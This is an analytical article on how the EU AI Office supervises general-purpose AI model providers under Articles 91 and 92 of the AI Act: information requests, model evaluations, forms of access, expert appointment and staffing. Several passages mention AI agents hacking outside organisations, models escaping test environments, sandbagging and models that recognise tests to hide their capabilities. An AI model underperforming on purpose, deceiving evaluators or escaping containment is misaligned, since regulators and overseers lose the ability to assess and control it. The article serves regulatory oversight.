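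The first paragraph of the article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, covers two kinds of material. One is the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as the technical description of the model and, for a model with systemic risk, the records of its risk assessments. Article 53 already obliges most providers to hand over their technical documentation when the Office asks, and Article 91 adds a deadline and a separate penalty for that material.

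The other kind is any additional information that the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This is much broader because it can include material that the Act never required anyone to write up, such as raw test results, logs of who could access the model's parameters, or correspondence with outside testers. Many open-source developers are exempt from the duty to keep technical documentation, but the Commission can still ask them how they wrote their copyright policy. The information must be necessary, so the Commission could not use Article 91 to find out what a developer plans to charge next year unless the answer had some bearing on the developer's duties under the Act. The Commission can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its own tasks.

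Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum deadline. The statement of purpose is the provider's main protection, because without it the provider cannot judge whether a question is necessary. In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a long and detailed demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect anyone, which probably lets it describe its purpose in more general terms. But a provider could still object to questions with no visible connection to any duty in the Act.

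The provider or its authorised representative must answer. If the provider is a company, the people who can represent it by law or under its statutes must answer for it. Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The article does not say the same about authorised representatives, but Article 101 allows fines only on providers, so a provider could also be fined for its representative's mistake. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, and a company that passed on an engineer's wrong figure without checking it would struggle to deny negligence.

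### Talks before a formal request

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with a provider how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. The European Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and said before August 2026 that the Office would continue and might intensify them once its powers began. The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Act does not mention the dialogues, so it sets no rules for them and does not oblige a provider to take part.

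The structured dialogue, by contrast, is in the Act. Under Article 91, the Office may start one before the Commission sends a request, but the article does not specify how long it lasts, what it covers or how it is recorded. The Office would probably use it to learn which documents exist and what the provider calls them, and the provider to warn that a question would take months to answer, before either side faces a deadline. Since the dialogue is optional for the Office, a provider cannot insist on one or treat a request as invalid because the Office skipped it.

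Talking with a provider is quicker than exchanging letters, and its engineers can explain work they have not yet documented. But the fine for misleading information most naturally applies to answers to a formal request, so a provider that gives an overly favourable account in an informal meeting mainly risks losing the Office's trust.

Talks also depend on the provider's willingness to share. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory training summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies are also the most likely to have models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen said that information requests would "become mandatory" in August (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's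 AI Office*).

### The first round, August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as a representative for model providers.

The news came out two days later, on 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. A spokesman said the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend. On 1 September the Commission confirmed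 them more widely, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Some reports therefore date the requests to 1 September, about a week after they were sent.

The round had two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright. The safety questions went to some providers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

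She told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations, and in early December it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

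Some providers of advanced models received no safety questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. That gives companies a good reason to cooperate informally. But the Commission has no formal answers from those providers on these points, so it would find it harder to fine them if what they said in the dialogues turned out to be misleading.

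The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. In this case, the formal letters followed a failed attempt at dialogue, as the Office had said they would.

The Office could also check part of this subject before writing to anyone, because the training summary is public and follows a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary should describe the public and private datasets used and list every large public one. For material scraped from the web, it should give the names of the crawlers, the collection period, the type of content and the top 10% of the domains scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000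 domains, whichever is lower. A missing summary or domain list is easy to notice, but it is much harder to tell when a list omits a website whose owner might sue.

Accounts differ on which companies received which questions. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, which carries a Reuters report from October, the safety questions went to more than 30 companies in August and the copyright questions followed later. Euractiv reports that 30 or more companies received the copyright questions and a smaller group received the safety questions. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it is based on an interview from the week of the letters and fits Mätzler's statement that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

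The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had also written to Chinese companies. She said she was assessing the responses, so at least some recipients had answered within about six and a half weeks.

Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He takes the letters as a sign that the Office now expects providers to know already whether their models are covered and carry systemic risk, to have drafted their documents and appointed a representative, and either to have signed the Code of Practice or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

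### What "simple request" means

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks made them sound less important than they were. The phrase has a settled meaning in EU competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs cartels and abuses of market power, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company can leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. Companies often answer anyway because they know the Commission may follow with a formal decision, which they must answer fully and on time.

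The DSA also lets the Commission ask for information by simple request or by decision. Under Articles 67 and 74, the Commission can fine a platform for a false or incomplete answer to either, but it can fine a platform for failing to reply only if the request was made by decision.

| Type of request | Maximum fine for a false answer | Maximum fine for no answer | Maximum daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
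| Competition law, simple request | 1% of turnover | None | None |
| Competition law, decision | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| DSA, simple request | 1% of turnover | None | None |
| DSA, decision | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| AI Act, Article 91 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

The AI Act has only one kind of request. Article 91 mentions neither simple requests nor decisions, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request or for answering it incorrectly. On that wording, a company that ignored the August letter risked a fine, whatever the Commission had called the letter.

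One argument against fining providers for not answering a request is that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn them about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about a fine for silence. The DSA prescribes the same warning for a simple request, whereas Article 92, on access to models, requires a warning about the fine for refusing. The legislators may have intended a weaker power for documents, but if so, they did not make an exception for it in Article 101. A court would probably give more weight to the article that creates the penalty than to the one that lists what a request must contain.

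The Commission seems to be following the competition-law sequence anyway. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. Article 91 does not require this second request, so the label probably reflects what the Commission intends to do more than what the law allows. A company that kept silent in September could argue that it relied on a label with a well-known meaning, since the Court of Justice protects expectations that an EU institution has raised by precise assurances, but a label alone is a weak assurance. A company that sent a false answer could not use this argument at all, because competition law and the DSA both allow fines for false answers to simple requests.

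The label could also determine whether a provider can challenge a request in court. EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, and a simple request in competition law has none. If a provider can be fined 3% of its turnover for not replying, the request looks binding, and the provider should be able to challenge it immediately. If the Commission argued in court that a letter was only a simple request and so could not be challenged, it would undermine any later fine for ignoring that letter.

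### What a request may not uncover

A provider replies to a request with its own account, which can be true but incomplete. If the Commission asks how a developer monitors the use of its models, for example, the developer might describe its checks on customers in detail and leave out its own staff, who may be using a more capable model with fewer checks. To call the answer incomplete, the Commission would have to suspect that something was missing and then show that its question covered internal use. Broad questions therefore risk omissions like this, but the Office needs to know a good deal about the company already to ask precise ones.

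Sending similar questions to several developers helps a little. If most describe a safeguard and one does not mention it, the Office knows to ask that developer about it. But comparing answers can't reveal a problem that all of them have left out.

The Office also has few outside sources for checking a provider's answers. Under the DSA, the Commission can send requests to others who may know about a suspected infringement in the course of their business, including auditors, but Article 91 of the AI Act covers only the provider. A cloud company could confirm how much computing power a training run used, and an outside tester could say whether the provider took its advice. The Office can ask them, but Article 91 does not oblige them to answer, and a contract with the provider may forbid them to.

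The Act gives the Commission no express power to enter a model provider's premises either. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the seven articles on supervising model providers, Articles 88 to 94, and none is about inspections or interviews. Article 91 covers information that the provider supplies, and Article 92 covers access to the model, so neither provides for entry to premises. *Article 94* gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 14 of that regulation lets national authorities make unannounced inspections, but Article 94 does not mention that power. Since the legislators borrowed the companies' rights from that law but not the authorities' powers, it would be hard to argue that the Act implies an inspection power.

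Other EU laws provide for inspections. In December 2025 the Commission made an unannounced visit to the online retailer Temu in Ireland under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission has since set out its preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests during the visit, including requests about its IT systems and business records. A company can obstruct an inspection too, but the officials visiting Temu were there to see what it did not hand over.

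An inspection power would have some value even against companies whose laboratories are in California or Hangzhou, because staff in a European office can often open files stored elsewhere. In 2024 the EU's General Court declined to suspend an inspection decision under which the Commission had demanded that the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, provide emails held in China.

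The Commission's main alternative to requesting documents about a model is to evaluate the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's text of the procedural regulation allows it to require access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testing can show that a safeguard does not work, but not whether managers knew this when they released the model. Emails and minutes can contain that evidence, which would matter for proving intent.

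The remaining protection against developers withholding information is deterrence. If the Commission closes a case based on incomplete or misleading information, it can reopen the case, and it has at least five years to impose a fine. Throughout that time, anyone who has seen a hidden document could reveal it, including people who leave for a competitor. This makes the threat fairly effective for a report that fifty employees have read, but it is a weak deterrent against avoiding a test for fear of the result.

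### Can a provider refuse to incriminate itself?

EU law gives a provider only a narrow right to refuse to answer because the answer would incriminate it. In *Orkem*, a 1989 judgment about an investigation of plastics producers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can require a company to supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but cannot compel it to give answers that would admit the infringement.

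The AI Act's articles on model providers do not mention this privilege. Article 94 brings in other rights, such as the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally to have at least ten working days to comment before the authority takes it. But the Court based *Orkem* on the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law, so the privilege very probably applies to Article 91 as well. If so, the Commission could ask what limits a developer had placed on its agents' internet access on a given day, but could not require the developer to explain why it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

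The distinction between stating a fact and admitting a breach is less clear when the provider has a duty to have the document. If the Commission asks for a risk assessment that the provider never made, answering "We have none" states a fact but comes very close to admitting a breach of Article 55. Still, the provider gains little by refusing to answer, because it had to make the assessment even if nobody asked for it, and the Commission can point to its failure to produce one. The Act requires so much documentation, and *Orkem* does not protect existing documents, so the privilege is likely to matter less here than in cartel cases, where companies try not to leave records.

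The privilege against self-incrimination protects companies from being compelled to make admissions. In competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", so it cannot claim that the Commission forced an admission from it. If the August letters, also labelled "simple requests", were voluntary in the same sense, a provider that incriminated itself in its reply probably cannot invoke the privilege.

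Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob*, a 2021 case about insider dealing, the Court held that a natural person may stay silent when their answers could establish their liability for an offence with punitive penalties. The Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so someone who releases a model under their own name might be able to refuse questions that a company would have to answer.

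In competition cases, the Commission may not read a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence. The Court has limited this protection to lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area and has excluded in-house counsel. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could ask for a memo in which an American developer's in-house lawyers doubt that a safeguard is adequate.

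## Evaluation of a model by the Commission or its experts

Under Article 92, the Commission can learn things about a model that its provider does not know or has not written down. It can run the model, study its internal workings or inspect the servers that host it, using its own staff or outside experts it appoints.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. First, the Office can assess whether the provider of any general-purpose model complies with its duties, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Second, it can investigate systemic risks at EU level from models with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Office does not have to request documents before an evaluation on the second ground.

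An incomplete answer to a request is clearly "insufficient". A complete answer that cannot settle the question probably is too. For example, a provider might report that its filters block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, but no document can prove that the filters would withstand a determined attacker. The provider could still argue that the Office should have asked further questions first. In the spring 2026 consultation on the draft procedural regulation, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to make access to a model a last resort. The Commission did not adopt this rule, which would have restricted its evaluations of systemic risk more than the Act does.

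The AI Office has less power to evaluate models just below the threshold for systemic risk. It could test whether their providers comply with Article 53, but that article covers documentation and copyright, which would hardly justify testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen. The Commission would probably have to designate the model as having systemic risk before the Office could run such a test.

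### From the AI Board to the result

Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, though Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. The Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory because it might show that the Office did not need access to the model, but the Commission left it optional. The dialogue could also help the Office learn which versions of the model exist, which it needs to know to request access to them.

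To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that states its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the possible fines. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It can set minimum requirements for speed and for the number of requests the provider's servers must handle. Before the deadline expires, the provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons.

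The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land (2026), objected that the draft offered no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and the final text does not add one.

Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation prescribes how to test a model, how long to test it or what result counts as a failure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone is not enough, because providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. The Office will have to make such choices too, preferably before it sees the results.

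An evaluation result that raises serious concern about a systemic risk can lead to an order to reduce the risk, and evidence of a breach can support a fine. The rules do not require the Commission to publish anything. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation does not include this.

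### What each form of access can reveal

The procedural regulation gives a non-exhaustive list of six forms of access that the Commission may require in a decision. The form of access affects how much of a model outside testers can examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box and white-box access, which expose some or all of its internal workings.

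The simplest form of access is an API (application programming interface), which lets software send prompts to the model and receive answers. Testers can use it to ask for help with a dangerous task and to try to get around refusals. They learn more if they can also read the model's written reasoning. But they see only how the model responds to prompts they thought of trying, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

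A provider can also configure an API to return the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample answers would need about 100,000 attempts to see it. A tester who has the probabilities can run the model once on that exact answer and calculate how likely it is.

The regulation does not define "internal access". It most naturally means using the model as the provider's staff do, through tools that customers don't have. Staff may have copies of the model from different stages of training, or a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Comparing this version with the released one shows whether the released model cannot do something dangerous or only refuses to.

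Source code is the software used to train and run the model. Reading it reveals little about what the model has learned, but can show how the filters work, whether they cover every route to the model, and whether the software treats a tester's account differently from a customer's. BSA wanted source code off the list because it saw no benefit that would justify the risk of leaks to competitors. Removing it from the list would have changed little, since Article 92 itself mentions source code.

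The weights are the model's parameters. Testers who can work with them can train the model further (fine-tuning) to see whether hidden abilities emerge. This also shows what a thief could turn the model into. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. Testers can get this access without a copy of the weights by running their own analyses on the provider's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access.

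Access to the hosting infrastructure also helps evaluators assess how well the provider protects the weights from theft and whether its test environments are properly isolated. It can also let them confirm that they are testing the same model that customers use. BSA objected that providers often do not control these servers. Cloud companies host many models, and an open model may run on thousands of computers that its developer does not know about. The final text still does not limit this form of access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, although a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to provide access to another company's data centre.

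The last item is access to inspect and modify the "system state" while the model is running. The regulation does not define this term either. It probably covers the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while processing a prompt, and perhaps an agent's memory and tools. Testers can change activations to experiment on the model's internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell describe steering vectors, which testers add to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction, such as greater caution. If weakening one internal feature makes a model stop deceiving its users, that feature probably contributed to the deception.

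BSA wanted to delete "modify", arguing that Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models and that the word could let it alter a model while customers are using it. The Commission kept the word. The experiments only need a separate copy of the model running on the provider's servers, so a decision could easily rule out changes to the version that customers use.

The list does not mention training data, which the Office would probably have to request under Article 91. Testers with grey-box access can sometimes estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, which might help the Office check a provider's training summary. But these estimates are often unreliable for large language models, and searching the dataset itself would provide much better evidence.

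### Employee access, obstacles and logs

Under the procedural regulation, access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go further. This helps the Office, because a company whose researchers already use a version without safeguards cannot easily claim that providing it is impossible. AI & Partners complained that the standard would vary from one provider to another. It does, since some companies let many researchers work with the weights and others only a few. But a provider cannot limit the Office by restricting its own staff, because access can go beyond what employees have. The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

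The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Caps on the number of prompts are an obvious example, because they can keep testers from collecting enough results for statistical conclusions. Uuk wanted an explicit right to test models both with and without their safeguards. The final text does not mention this, but a filter that blocks every question about explosives is clearly such a constraint if the purpose is to measure what a model knows about them. It is less clear whether a provider must create a version without safeguards if it does not have one.

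The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs of its access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' prompts might work out what they were looking for and adjust the model before they finished. Uuk supported the power for this reason, but several respondents opposed it:

- CCIA Europe argued that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires.
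- BSA objected that without logs a provider could not check whether the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides.
- The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that the Commission might find it harder to show what its testers had done, and so to justify measures against a provider.

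The actuaries' objection should worry the Commission most, because a provider facing a large fine will examine every step of the test. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by keeping its own full records and letting the provider log when testers connect but not what they ask, which the regulation permits but does not require.

### How the Commission appoints experts

The standard way to appoint outside experts is a public call for expressions of interest, which sets the selection criteria. The Commission can put applicants on a standing list and later choose from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or select experts through public procurement.

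CCIA Europe objected to using panel members as evaluators, since the panel can issue the alert that leads to an evaluation. Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint them, so no one could have expected it to rule them out. But a member who drafted an alert would be testing their own suspicion, so the Commission would do better to choose someone else for that evaluation.

Experts must be independent of all providers of AI systems and general-purpose models. To assess this, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether it has appointed the expert to evaluate models before. It must also take into account any contracts the expert has had with a provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation starts. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert.

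Uuk found this test weaker than those of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five. He also noted that a test based on contracts can miss research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. The final text partly addresses this by requiring a declaration of interests. It does not include the 12-month ban he proposed on working for a provider after an evaluation, so an expert could join a model's developer within a month of testing the model.

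Experts must commit to protecting confidential information and maintaining security protocols throughout their appointment. They also fall under Article 78(2) of the Act, which requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. CCIA Europe wanted adequate security to be a condition of appointment. The Commission must assess an expert's security in advance, but the text does not expressly forbid it from appointing someone whose security is poor.

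The provider can submit reasoned observations if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria, but the Commission decides whether to dismiss the expert. It may do so if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider's claim, if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation does not specify when the provider learns the expert's name, or whether testing must wait while the Commission considers an objection.

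### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in enough detail to compare it with the regulation adopted on 20 July.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
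| Employee-level access | May include all levels granted to employees | May include these levels and go beyond them |
| How the provider must give access | In a timely and effective manner | Without undue delay, within the deadline and free of constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Disable and remove | Disable |
| Selecting experts | Open and transparent procedure, with exceptions | Call for expressions of interest and optional standing list, with the same exceptions |
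| Contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Objections to an expert | No formal right | Reasoned observations |

Industry gained more on the choice of experts than on access. All six forms of access remained, including access to the weights and the power to modify the system state, and the employee benchmark became broader. The requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives partly meets the request of BSA and AI & Partners, who wanted access to be "necessary and proportionate", a stricter test. The Commission's decisions must be proportionate in any case, because that is a general principle of EU law.

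### An example: a model with suspected cyber capabilities

Suppose outside researchers suspect that a newly released model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The model has systemic risk, and the provider reports that the model solved only a few of the company's own hacking tests. The Office consults the Board and opens a structured dialogue with the provider. It learns that the provider ran those tests with the safeguards on and that the provider's staff also use a helpful-only version of the model.

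In its decision, the Commission would cite systemic risk as its ground and explain that it wants to measure the model's hacking ability and find out whether the safeguards keep customers from using that ability. It might demand API access to both versions for 20 working days, including their written reasoning, and permission to fine-tune a separate copy on the provider's servers. The testers would connect the model to a simulated network cut off from the internet. They would not need to take the weights away or see the training code, so a demand for either would be hard to justify.

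The decision should also set a minimum number of runs that the testers can do at once. If they try 50 tasks 20 times on each of two versions, they need 2,000 runs. At four hours each, these take 8,000 hours. With 100 runs at a time, the testers would finish in just over three days, but with only five at a time they would need about 67 days.

If the helpful-only version completed 30 tasks and the released version completed two, the model would have the dangerous ability, and safety would depend on the safeguards. The testers would then spend their remaining time trying to break the safeguards. The Commission might also adopt a second decision to inspect how the provider protects the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

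If both versions failed nearly every task, the testers could fine-tune the copy on a few worked solutions to similar problems. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model had been able to do the tasks all along.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can behave differently when they detect a test. Uuk cites METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its methods were not robust to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised a related concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test.

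Disabling the provider's logs does not prevent a model from recognising a test, because it can still notice that a task looks artificial. Testers can make tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning or use fine-tuning. They can also try to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Because none of these methods is conclusive, a test that reveals a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. The Commission should therefore be slower to close a case after a good result than to act on a bad one.

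Time also affects how much testers can find. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They report that in three weeks or less testers can usually find only obvious problems, with no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Unlike testers who depend on a developer's goodwill, the Commission can set the length of access by decision.

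### Security of the weights

The deepest forms of access carry the greatest security risk, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards. BSA cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack model weights. BSA also warns that an EU demand for weights could encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or hostile aims. These are good reasons to keep the weights on the provider's machines, but weaker reasons to deny testers any use of them, since most of the analysis can be done there.

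Even remote access has risks. Charnock and colleagues note that testers could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that deeper access might let them reconstruct parts of the model. Tlaie and Farrell consider testing at the provider's premises the best format, but in March 2025 they did not yet think it feasible. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Secure enclaves could also help. These are protected areas of a computer where testers and providers can combine code and data without revealing them to each other. They are still awkward to use at scale, partly because everyone has to be online at the same time.

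### The shortage of independent experts

Few people outside the developers and their contractors have tested advanced models, so the look-back period is most likely to apply to the best-qualified candidates. Uuk proposed ignoring past ties to providers until August 2028, so that engineers could move from industry into testing, and then applying stricter rules. The Commission chose a flexible test with no transition period. It can appoint someone with recent industry experience, but would have to defend the choice if the provider objected.

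CCIA Europe also objected that one expert could evaluate several competing providers, which might spread trade secrets or lead the regulator to miss the same problems in each provider's models. The final rules still allow this. A ban would reduce the risk of leaks but quickly use up the supply of experts and prevent anyone from comparing models directly. The Office's capacity to evaluate models with its own staff and contractors will therefore be important.

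### Testing before release

The AI Act gives the Commission no express general power to evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can do so. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development from its scope before a model reaches the market (text from Osborne Clarke). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point (text from Springlex).

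The Commission's case for evaluating an unreleased model is strongest when the model is a new version of one already on the market. Its guidelines treat all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so it could argue that the exclusion ended with the first release. For a model from a new pre-training run, it would have to rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks arising from development. The procedural regulation also mentions urgent measures to keep a model off the market, but as an implementing regulation it cannot extend the Act. A provider would therefore have a strong argument for refusing access to a model from a new pre-training run.

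This gap matters most for open models. After a developer publishes the weights, the Commission can test the model without asking anyone, but it cannot retrieve downloaded copies. Testing after release can still help if a model is available only through the provider's servers, although the public is exposed to any danger while the tests run. Euronews reports that the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised a similar question about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

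### No publicly known evaluation so far

By early December 2026, no Article 92 evaluation was publicly known. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned the power to evaluate models on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. So far, the Office is known to have used only its power to request information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Office sent requests to the two companies after finding the material they had volunteered insufficient.

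If the Office also finds their formal replies insufficient, it will have grounds to test their models for compliance. It does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could already be under way. But the Office would first have had to consult a Board that represents all 27 member states, and news of such a wide consultation would probably have reached the press.

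## Staff, money and technical capacity to test models

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Two of its six units supervise model providers. The AI Regulation and Compliance unit does much of the legal work, and the AI Safety unit studies systemic risks and tests models. The other four mostly promote AI, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists their areas as robotics and research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The Office also has one adviser for science and one for international affairs.

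### How many people supervise models

On 28 July 2026, five days before the Commission's powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would exercise those powers had 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen had told the European Parliament around the start of June that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds.

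The larger number is the staff of the whole Office, and the smaller one is almost certainly the staff of the AI Safety unit. A Commission official gave the fullest breakdown to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Staff turnover could explain differences this small, as could different ways of counting trainees and officials on loan from national governments.

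The Office has grown quite a lot since late 2024, when the German MEP Axel Voss wrote in the European Business Review that it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act.

| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit | Regulation and Compliance unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About 85 | | |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | |
| 28 July 2026 | | 36 | |
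| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 |
| Late September 2026 | | About 40 | |

According to the 30 July figures, the two units have 72 people, about half the Office's staff. They don't all work on models, because the Office also writes guidelines, helps national authorities and, since August, supervises many AI systems. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. SaferAI belongs to a group of contractors that the Office pays for technical help, so she is well placed to know, but her organisation could also gain from a bigger Office budget. Probably between 35 and 72 people, then, supervise models.

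### The posts planned for 2027

Soares described 38 new posts at the Office as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The next day, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was adding those 38 staff, who would begin monitoring AI companies.

The European Commission's vacancy notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates that there will be about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in the two units that supervise models. This supports Soares, who is probably describing the same posts. The Commission invites applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. If it fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 72 people to about 110.

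Earlier hiring took longer than planned. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but it had only 145 the following July. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more people to handle the Office's new work on AI systems and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision. It is unclear whether the 38 posts are part of those 53.

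### Pay, contracts and nationality

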